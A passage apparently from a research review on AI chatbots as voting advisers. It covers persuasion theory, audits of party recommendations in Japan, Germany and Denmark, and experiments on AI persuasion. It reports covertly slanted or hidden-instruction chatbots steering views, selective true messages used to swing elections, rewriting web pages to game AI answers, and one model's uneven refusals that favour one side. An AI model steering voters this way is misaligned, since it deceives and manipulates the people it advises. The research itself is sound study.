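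No public message can win this election for the challenger, because any belief that makes left-wing voters prefer him makes right-wing voters prefer the status quo. But he can privately tell left-wing voters whether his position is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right-wing voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range is just attractive enough to win the votes of the group that hears about it. Both groups vote for him whenever his position is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time, and he has told neither group anything false. If right-wing voters are more extreme, with an ideal of 0.5, his best chance of winning rises to about 34%. The method fails only if he can't win without voters who already have exactly the policy they want.

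Private messages can guarantee a candidate's win even when no public message could. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters. One always prefers the sender's candidate, and the other six form three pairs. Each pair gains half a point from the candidate in one of three equally likely situations, a different one for each pair, and loses a point in the other two. The sender privately recommends the candidate to the three voters who would gain, plus one of the other four at random. A paired voter who gets the recommendation is in her good situation two times in three, so she breaks even on average and follows it. The candidate therefore always gets four of the seven votes. With a public message, a pair supports the candidate only if its good situation is at least two-thirds likely. That can't be true for two pairs at once,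 so the candidate gets at most three votes and never wins.

A public message can be more powerful than this. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters and three equally likely situations. In each situation, a proposal gives a different voter 1.1 points and takes one point from each of the other two. With no information or full information, the majority rejects it. But a politician can run a public study that always rules out one of the two false situations. The voter who would have gained in that situation now knows they will lose. The other two have an even chance of gaining 1.1 points or losing 1, so they vote yes. The proposal always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 points on average.

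Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the public study that best serves a politician never leaves a majority of voters better off than no study would. It can leave a majority worse off even when all the voters would agree if fully informed, because they may differ in how much they stand to gain or lose. Under unanimity, where every voter has a veto, the study can't leave anyone worse off on average.

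### When voters know something themselves

Gradwohl and colleagues study private messages to voters who, unlike those in the 0.6 example, have information of their own. Candidates A and B are equally likely to be the better one, and each voter has a private clue that is right 55% of the time. A large electorate voting on these clues alone would almost certainly choose the better candidate, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

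A platform that favors A can overturn this. If A is better, it tells everyone so. If B is better, it tells a random 70% of voters that A is better and tells the other 30% the truth. Even a voter whose clue pointed to B gives A a 54% chance of being better when she hears "A", so everyone who hears "A" votes for A, and A always wins. A single voter deciding alone would still choose B 30% of the time when B is better.

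Better-informed voters are harder to steer. Suppose the platform's messages are exactly as accurate as the voters' own clues, and a voter chooses B only if both point to B. If B is better and both are right 70% of the time, only 49% of voters (0.7 × 0.7) choose B, so A wins. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that once clues are right more than about 71% of the time (the square root of one-half), no scheme of this kind can change the result.

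The messages in this last scheme are wrong in A's favor as often as in B's. When clues are right between about 67% and 71% of the time, every scheme that works is either balanced like this or wrong more often in B's favor. An auditor who checked whether an adviser's errors favored one candidate could therefore clear an adviser that was deciding the election.

### Planning private and public answers

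Private answers are also easier to plan. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) assumes that each voter's choice depends only on her own belief about the candidates, and that the sender knows every voter's preferences. It proves that a computer can quickly find the private answers that are best for the sender, both under plurality and when a candidate needs a fixed number of votes. The sender can work out how often each voter would accept a recommendation, then arrange them so that enough recommendations coincide.

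A public answer gives every voter the same information, so the sender has to find a winning group of voters whom it can satisfy. When voters' preferences vary, there are a huge number of possible groups. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best achievable chance of winning, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, found that the problem stays hard even if the sender settles for a roughly optimal plan and voters tolerate slightly bad advice.

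Like the earlier hardness results, these describe worst cases. When all voters want the same thing, finding the best public answer takes one line of algebra. In that case, the low limit on what a public answer can achieve is a better protection than the difficulty of planning one.

### How well the theory fits a chatbot

A chatbot does commit to a policy in one sense. Its training and written instructions shape how it will answer before any particular voter asks. Gradwohl and colleagues interpret a social media platform's algorithm in this way, and the analogy with a chatbot seems reasonable. But an operator can change the instructions overnight without telling anyone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* shows the cost of this to the sender, since messages persuade less when receivers can't be sure that the sender has kept to its policy. (The paper's example is a central bank trying to encourage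 investment.)

Commitment matters less when voters can verify the facts. Titova's challenger makes no commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), a sender privately runs tests and chooses which verifiable results to show to a receiver who doesn't know how many tests were run. Under general conditions, the sender does as well as if it had committed to a policy. A chatbot that cites real votes and speeches but leaves others out is in much the same position.

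The assumption that voters know the adviser's policy is much less realistic. Most voters have no way of finding out how a chatbot chooses what to mention. If voters wrongly believe that the adviser is impartial, the 3/7 limit no longer applies, and an adviser that always names *c* gets *c* elected every time. If they distrust it completely, it has no effect. So 0.6 and 0.9 aren't forecasts, and only experiments can show how far real voters follow factual claims. The example also assumes that everyone consults the adviser. If only one voter in thirty did, *c* would lose whatever the adviser said, because all the others would vote for *d*.

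Voters can weaken this steering by comparing answers. Suppose two of the three voters in the private example compare theirs. If the answers differ, *c* must be worse, and both vote for *d*. *c* then wins only when *c* is better (probability 0.3), or when *c* is worse and the two who compared are the two who heard "*c*" (0.15). This cuts *c*'s chance from 0.75 to 0.45. If the adviser expected the conversation, its best plan would be to give those two voters the same answer, because they are a majority. *c*'s chance would then be 0.6, the same as with a public answer. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies cases between public and private, in which each person sees some of the sender's channels but not others.

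In a very large electorate, the private scheme would be easy to spot. When it steers voters toward the worse candidate, about half of them hear "*c*" and half hear "*d*", so ten random voters would all have the same answer only about once in 500 times. Differing answers from a real chatbot are much weaker evidence of steering, because voters care about different issues and a model's answer can depend on the order of the names. A useful comparison would need people who had described themselves to the chatbot in the same way.

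Requiring the same answer for everyone would therefore limit steering even by an adviser that never says anything false. If voters want the same thing and know how the adviser selects its answers, this rule would cap *c*'s chance at 0.6 instead of nearly 0.9. It would protect voters less if their interests conflict, as in Alonso and Câmara's example. Enforcing the rule would also be a problem, and it would stop the adviser from tailoring a comparison to what a voter cares about, which is much of the reason for asking an adviser.

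Titova proposes publishing every political advertisement instead, which would still let campaigns send different messages to different people. In the three-issue example, publishing the answers works better than making them uniform. If everyone hears only about housing, *c* wins with probability 0.6. If each voter hears about a different issue but also reads what the others heard, they all learn about all three, and *c* wins only when *c* is the better candidate. This depends on voters, or someone they trust, reading the published answers.

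## What today's assistants say when asked to compare candidates

The adviser in those models has a favorite candidate and plans its advice to help that candidate. A real chatbot's advice can favor a candidate without any plan, and researchers can look for this pattern using only the chatbot's answers. In an audit, they ask the chatbot the same question many times on behalf of different invented voters and count how often it gives each answer.

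An answer that looks wrong may come from a consistent slant in the model, which adds up across voters, or from scattered error, which tends to cancel out. The model may also have read the voter's views in a reasonable way that the researcher didn't expect, in which case following its answer could bring the voter's ballot closer to her true ranking. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting recommendations. They need an independent measure of which party fits the voter, and many audits don't have one.

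The largest audit covered the 2024 US presidential campaign. MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily until the November vote and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune's *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. The researchers called the models "sensitive to steering". Cen, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that instead of personalizing at once, a chatbot might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape it. The models are now long out of date, but later researchers have reused the data.

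### Japan's election of February 2026

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) audited AI voting advice in unusual detail during the last week of Japan's Lower House campaign. They studied the party ballot, which offered a choice of eleven parties, because voters have less reason to vote tactically on it.

Each prompt gave an invented voter's sex, region and urban or rural home, and told the model to search the web and name one party on the first line. Most prompts also stated the voter's view on their most important issue. The researchers wrote a left-wing and a right-wing view for each of twelve issues. They sent 36,300 prompts to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched posts on X.

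A voter's stated view on amending Japan's pacifist constitution could move a party's share of the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while the voter's sex, region and type of area typically moved it by 0.5 to 7. With no view stated, the Communist Party got between 0% and 7% of the recommendations, and three of the five models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 41% to 50% of the time. The Communists' share rose by 37 to 98 points when the voter opposed an amendment, and the LDP's rose by 50 to 68 points when she supported one.

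Hall (2026) points out in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that the Communists hold only about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. They also aren't the only party that fits these voters. On every issue where they took a left-wing position, at least one other party took the same one, most often the Social Democrats.

Suppose 300 voters tell a model only that they oppose amending the constitution. The Communist, Social Democratic and Reiwa parties suit them equally well on that issue, so the model could defensibly recommend any of the three to each voter. If it broke the ties evenly, it would recommend each party to about 100 voters. At the rates in the audit, Grok would recommend the Communists to nearly all 300. Someone who graded the answers one at a time would find no mistakes, even though Grok consistently favored the Communists over two equally suitable parties.

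Other recommendations are harder to defend. The table compares some of the models' answers with the parties' replies to a questionnaire from the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. The last column gives the lowest and highest change among the five models, relative to prompts that stated no view.

| Voter's view | Parties furthest in that direction | Change in recommendations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and welfare, not more defense spending | Communists, Social Democrats | Communists: +58 to +87 |
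| Defense spending above 2% of GDP | Innovation | LDP: +22 to +74 |
| Closer ties with China | Innovation, Social Democrats | Communists: 0 to +60 |
| More foreign workers | Centrist Reform, Communists, Social Democrats | LDP: −9 to +72 |

The recommendations to voters who wanted higher defense spending were as odd as those involving the Communists. Both versions of Grok recommended the LDP to about 99% of these voters, although the LDP had said it would keep spending at around 2% and only Innovation wanted to go higher. On China, the Communists had answered "neither", but GPT-5 Mini still recommended them to most of the voters who wanted closer ties with the country.

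These mismatches suggest that the models may connect an issue with one well-known party and name that party without comparing all eleven. This would help whichever party is best known for an issue, on the left or the right. The mismatches don't prove that the models were wrong, because a party's record can differ from its questionnaire answer, and the prompts were worded differently from the questionnaire.

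The prompts also listed the parties in the same order every time, with the LDP first. Given how much order matters in other tests, some of the LDP's lead when voters stated no view could come from being listed first.

Refusals were uneven too. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party in 55% of prompts with no stated view, 21% of those with a right-wing view and 16% of those with a left-wing one. It declined in 38% of prompts from voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. Refusals can favor a party if one side's voters get advice more often than the other's, even though each refusal looks neutral in a single conversation.

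Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test on March 17 with four larger models: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With web search on, left-wing views raised the Communists' share by 39 to 60 points on average. The follow-up was small. Each model received 100 prompts in each condition, and only four of those prompts stated no view. The test also took place five weeks after the election, so the models could look up the result.

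### What the models had read

Miyazaki and Hall trace the Communists' advantage to the web pages that models can read. The party's website is fully open and includes its daily newspaper, Akahata, whose pages look like those of any other news outlet, but major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. Party sites were the largest type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and the Communist Party's site was among the three most cited for GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok.

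The researchers also asked models 100 times to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations. The models almost always recognized newspapers and television networks, but they sometimes labeled party pages as news. Labeling the party paper Akahata as news isn't clearly a mistake, since it publishes news articles and signed editorials. But a model that treats it as an independent newspaper would give the party's account of itself too much weight.

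The explanation is plausible, but the study's results don't prove it. Grok without X relied mainly on national newspapers, which were the most common type of source in 48% of its answers. Left-wing views still raised its Communist recommendations by about 60 points on average, compared with about 53 for GPT-5 Mini, which relied much more on party sites.

Turning off web search didn't remove the pattern either. The pattern weakened considerably in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini but held steady or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Among the larger models, GPT-5.4's average effect was 56 points with search and 60 without, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 43 with search and 42 without. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 of 100 prompts without search. Open party pages could still have shaped these answers through the models' training data. A direct test would block the party's site from the search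 results and rerun the same prompts.

Changing the sources had a modest effect in the one comparison that kept the model the same. When Grok could search X as well as the web, no party's share changed by more than about two points. Reiwa gained the most, and the LDP and the Communists lost a little.

If sources do matter, parties have a reason to write for chatbots. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) tested how much parties could gain from generative engine optimization, which means rewriting web pages to feature more prominently in AI-written answers. They gave a model a fixed set of pages and an election question, then replaced one page with a rewritten version and asked again. The pages came from the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 Japanese one. GPT-4o Mini did the rewriting, so a campaign could do the same at very little cost.

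Asking the rewriter only for a better page rarely helped the intended party, partly because 92% of the American pages mentioned both main parties. Telling it which party to promote worked more often. Organizing the page more clearly and arguing how the party differed from its rivals helped more than adding quotations and statistics.

The gains were small in absolute terms. For the three Japanese parties with the fewest votes, reorganizing one page raised the chance that an answer mentioned the party from 28.6% to 32.7%. The share of answers that gave the party more words than any other rose from 2.3% to 3.5%. The US Democrats' average share of words rose from about 54% to 56%. The reorganized page competed with around eight others in the American sets of pages and about 60 in the Japanese ones. The test doesn't show whether rewriting many pages would multiply the effect.

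Writing more about a party doesn't necessarily mean writing more favorably about it, and Zhang and Xiao didn't measure whether any recommendation changed. They also switched off live search, so the model never had to find a rewritten page. On the real web, a model might not keep citing that page for long. For most Japanese issues, fewer than one in ten of the pages that a model cited during the final week were cited on all seven days.

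Still, parties and candidates can get their own material into these answers more directly than into ordinary search results. Self-published pages, such as party websites, supplied 25% to 44% of the citations in the Japanese chatbot answers, compared with about 5% of the 2024 American Google results. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries and different kinds of question.

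### Checking the advice against a formula

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, had a separate measure of fit for every voter. They used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes and welfare, immigration, and climate policy, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave this information to Gemini 3 Flash, 20 people at a time, and asked which party each person should vote for.

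They then calculated which party was closest to each voter with a formula similar to those in voting advice applications. It multiplies the gap between voter and party on each issue by that issue's importance and adds up the results. The parties' positions came from a survey of experts.

Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of people. For just over half, the party it recommended was closer to their stated views than the one they had voted for. For about 12% it was further away, and for roughly a third it was the same party. People with little interest in politics or little formal education stood to gain the most. On these three issues, the average voter would have come closer to her own views by following Gemini's advice than by voting as she did.

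But the disagreements with the formula didn't cancel out. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of people, while the formula recommended it to 19% and 15% said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with the formula's 5%, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, another small party. Gemini disagreed with the formula for 32% of people, and the AfD's net gain of 10 percentage points equals nearly a third of those disagreements.

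Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the FDP. Most of the voters Die Linke lost were matched with the center-left SPD instead. Many voters probably rank the two parties in each swap next to each other, so the distortion could be as little as one reversed pair. But the German party vote records only a first choice, so reversing the top pair changes the vote.

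Whether this is a slant depends partly on the formula for matching voters with parties, and Atkinson and Saproza note that distance isn't the only option. Suppose a voter is at 8 on an immigration scale whose midpoint is 6, and two parties are at 7 and 11. The first is closer, but she may prefer the second if she wants the party that will push hardest in her direction. A model that matched voters this way would recommend the AfD more often. But it should also favor Die Linke over the more moderate SPD, and Gemini did the opposite.

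They also suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training text than small parties do because it gets so much coverage. That could explain why Die Linke and the BSW lost out, but it less easily explains why the AfD gained on the CDU/CSU, which is also well known. The study covers one model and three issues, and few real voters would describe themselves to a chatbot in numbers.

A Danish audit from February and March 2026 found a similar imbalance. The University of Copenhagen (2026), in *Researchers*, reports that a team led by Stephanie Brandl built fictitious voters from real candidates' questionnaire answers and asked several chatbots to recommend parties. The chatbots named the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. If the team used answers from those three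 parties' candidates, a reasonable reading of the voters' views is unlikely to explain that omission.

When Brandl's team asked the models for their own opinions, all of them were at or left of the center. But the parties they over-recommended range from the far left to the free-market right, so testing a chatbot's own politics seems a poor way to predict whom it will recommend.

### The American midterms

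Audits before the November 2026 midterms mostly tested whether chatbots gave accurate information about the rules for voting. In June, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 questions covered ordinary matters such as registration and mail ballots, and the other five contained false or disputed claims about elections.

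In English, 71% of the answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The models rejected the false claims roughly nine times in ten.

These mistakes don't involve comparing candidates, so they don't reverse any pairs on anyone's ballot. But they can keep a ballot from being cast or counted, and they don't affect all voters equally. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. If Spanish-speaking voters lean toward one candidate, errors about deadlines could hurt that candidate.

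The sources were also very different from those in Japan. Government sites supplied 60% of the citations for the ordinary questions, and no model showed a tendency to cite partisan pages. Election offices publish official answers about how to vote, but there are none about whom to vote for, so good sourcing on the first question is little evidence of good sourcing on the second.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) came closer to candidate comparisons by asking who was running. In January and February, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 89% of its answers about races for governor in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Those answers averaged more than five links to Wikipedia, and almost no answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site. The researchers found no factual errors in any of the 402 responses in that round, compared with an error rate of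 7% to 8% the previous fall. A list that omits a candidate still counts as accurate, but a voter who relies on it won't think to ask about the missing one.

Chatbots did much worse in another pre-midterm test, in which the company Forum AI asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure does not help predict an effect on an election, because it counts a poor source and a partisan slant as the same failure.

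Chatbots often decline at first to pick a candidate, as ChatGPT did with the West Virginia voter. Hall, who advises Forum AI and Meta, got much the same response when he asked GPT-5.4 about a congressional race in Florida. It then gave him a comparison that repeated what the candidates said about themselves. If a candidate claimed to care about affordability, it reported the claim without checking it against a voting record. Repeating claims this way treats both candidates alike but favors the one with the better slogans.

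Chatbots sometimes recommend candidates, as McQue reported the day before the midterms in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), the campaign group Ekō found Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommending candidates ahead of Brazil's 2026 elections, in breach of electoral law. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually named a party when pressed.

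No published audit of the midterms seems to have measured whether chatbots systematically favored some candidates. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that an MIT team has been collecting chatbots' answers about the races, but that its members said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the tools were becoming more accurate but probably benefited more vocal candidates.

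### What the audits don't measure

The Japanese, German and Danish audits all asked the model to name a single party. The answer shows the model's first choice but not how it ranks the other parties. To calculate ranking distortion, or the winner under Borda or Copeland's rule, a researcher would need to ask about every pair of parties for the same voter, presenting each pair in both orders.

Nearly all of the evidence also comes from single prompts, whereas real users add details, ask follow-up questions and push back. De la Fuente and colleagues describe their results as a best case because longer conversations might lead a model to tell people what they want to hear. They tested five of their six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards in the apps that voters use.

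The largest gap in the research may be that chatbots can draw on a user's earlier conversations, but researchers generally test them without any. Zhang and Xiao's experiment hints at what these tests miss. When they told GPT-4o Mini that the voter was a Democrat, it gave the Democrats 61% of the words it devoted to parties, compared with 50% when they said she was a Republican. For GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was only 3 percentage points.

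Three other profiles described a voter's interest in politics, religiosity and priorities without naming a party. With these, GPT-4o Mini's answers barely differed from its usual ones. GPT-5 Mini gave the Democrats 3 to 4 points more than usual with all three profiles, including the one meant to suggest a right-leaning voter. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the Democrats at most about one point more. A chatbot may have far more information about someone it has talked with for a year than these profiles contain. Measuring how that information affects its answers would require volunteers to ask about candidates from their own accounts.

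## How far voters follow the answers

How much a chatbot's slanted answers matter depends on uptake, the share of voters given such an answer who change their vote because of it. Researchers can estimate uptake by randomly assigning people to different conversations and comparing how they vote, or say they will vote. Most of these experiments test chatbots meant to persuade, and fewer test chatbots that people consult for advice, which is closer to a voter asking for a comparison of two candidates.

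### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Participants placed themselves on a 100-point scale between the two leading candidates and said whom they would vote for if the election were that day. They then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. Afterwards, they answered the same questions again.

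| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (points out of 100) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.2 to 3.1 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 to 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.3 to 9.5 |

These gaps are between people whose chatbots took opposite sides, so they are larger than the effect of one slanted adviser. The changes from before to after the conversation better show how far voters follow a single adviser. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share of stated votes by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4. In Canada, Mark Carney gained 5.0 points from the chatbot that favored him, and Pierre Poilievre gained 7.2 from his. If the two chatbots in Poland were equally effective, each had an effect of half the gap, or about 3 to 5 points in the first round and 6 to 7 in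 the runoff.

Judging by the American figures, most of Harris's gain from the pro-Harris chatbot came from people who hadn't planned to vote for either her or Trump, since the chatbot took only about 0.8 points from Trump. The chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters more likely to vote, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris when it focused on policy. That effect is small, but it is roughly four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were smaller in the United States than in Canada and Poland, probably because Americans had firmer views of their candidates, although the experiments didn't test that explanation.

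People with weaker opinions seem easier to persuade. Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favorable on a 100-point scale than those whose chatbot argued against it.

Much of the effect fades. About 34% of the change in Americans' preferences remained after about 41 days, according to a research summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

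### What makes the conversations persuasive

When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts and evidence, the preference gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also found that information was central to persuasion, in tests of 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. According to Waldron, people who had disagreed with the most persuasive version moved 25 points toward its position.

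Instructions to use more information don't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that such instructions reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 but slightly increased the effects of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.

The same paper compares chatbots with campaign advertisements. In its first experiment, with 12,988 people, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted support by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier study. People probably spent more time with the chatbots, since a typical conversation had seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot.

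Chatbots are also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in arguments about ten British policy issues. On average, the AI systems moved agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7.

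The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The participants' conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A voter who asks one question and reads a short comparison would get much less argument, so the effect on her may be smaller.

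The researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an amount too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation in January would therefore affect a November vote much less than one just before voting.

### From a score to a vote

A change in a voter's score doesn't necessarily change her vote. Suppose 100 voters have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and vote for *c* if their score is above 50. If a chatbot raises everyone's score by 10 points, about ten more voters choose *c*. If most voters instead feel strongly one way or the other and only four are just below 50, the same increase gains *c* four votes, compared with 30 votes if 30 voters are just below 50.

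This may explain why studies of policies tend to report much larger effects than studies of candidates. Many people have no firm view on in-state tuition, so a modest change in their score can move them from "neutral" to "support". Chen and colleagues grouped neutral answers with opposition, so every such move added to the effect.

Some studies also report how many people changed sides. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT challenged a mistaken belief that each participant held about economics. Among participants who received no warning about bias, 34.4% fully reversed their view. Some people give a different answer when asked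 twice even if nobody has tried to persuade them, so these figures aren't estimates of uptake.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants had a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without ensuring this. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

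For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against those participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

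The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a vote on a ballot proposal. The hidden persuasion changed about 1 vote in 100, too small a change to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation changed 21 in 100.

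Velez and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue its case. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Second, the mentions had little effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings saw more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

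Weak models probably don't explain the gap, because both models used on the service were highly persuasive in open conversations about basic income in a separate experiment. Timing may explain some of it, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was probably strongest. They canceled a planned follow-up survey, so how long either effect lasted is unknown.

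A company that wanted to sway its users could train a model to persuade or have it raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even with this restrained instruction, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

This experiment's result for hidden persuasion probably understates the effect on a voter who asks which of two candidates suits her better, because her question gives the chatbot an opening it lacked in the experiment. Such voters may be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, in which about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But the share of voters who ask could be much higher than the share of conversations, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may ask about her ballot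 only once.

### Voters who ask for advice

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied people who wanted help and didn't know the adviser was slanted. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, received the model's feedback, and could discuss it before deciding.

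Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion in this task. Only about 6% did so in the other task, where they used it to learn about obscure political topics, but the slanted models still changed some of their views. The experiment shows that a hidden slant can change decisions across party lines, but it doesn't estimate how far voters would follow an adviser, because nobody chose a candidate.

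Other researchers have tested advisers designed to be balanced. As Macdonald (2026) reports, Semra Sevi and colleagues built a chatbot that explained the parties' positions on issues each user cared about. They tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who had no party affiliation. Participants' knowledge of those positions improved by about 13 percentage points, but their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) found a similar result with a chatbot for California's 2024 ballot measures. Compared with a digital voter guide, it helped people answer in-depth questions but had no clear effect on how they voted.

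A balanced chatbot adviser may change people's votes but leave the totals about the same, by moving some voters toward one party and others away from it. To detect those changes, researchers need to know which party the advice favored for each person.

In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues studied 3,350 voters before the 2024 UK general election. They assigned about half to use a tool that asked 25 policy questions and ranked the parties. The others answered the same questions without seeing a ranking, so the researchers could work out what the tool would have recommended to them.

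The tool immediately raised the intention to vote for the top-ranked party by 3.7 percentage points. By the day after the election, the effect on reported votes was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. The effect was 6.7 points among people who had been undecided beforehand, while decided voters' choices hardly changed. When the researchers ignored the recommendations and counted how many people had switched parties, they found no effect.

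The tool's effects may be weaker outside a paid survey. In a parallel experiment with about 29,000 users of the public version, the top-ranked party's rating rose by about half as much. But British voters often vote tactically because only one candidate can win each seat. Counting tactical voters by the party they preferred nearly doubled the effect after the election, to 3 points.

Advice and persuasion can also have different effects on the same kind of decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person did not change what they gave, though with about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told an AI system to raise money for Save the Children, people who talked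 to it gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had a conversation about something else. The comparison is rough because the sums and charities differed, but an adviser that is trying to change a decision seems much more likely to do so.

### When a changed vote is a better one

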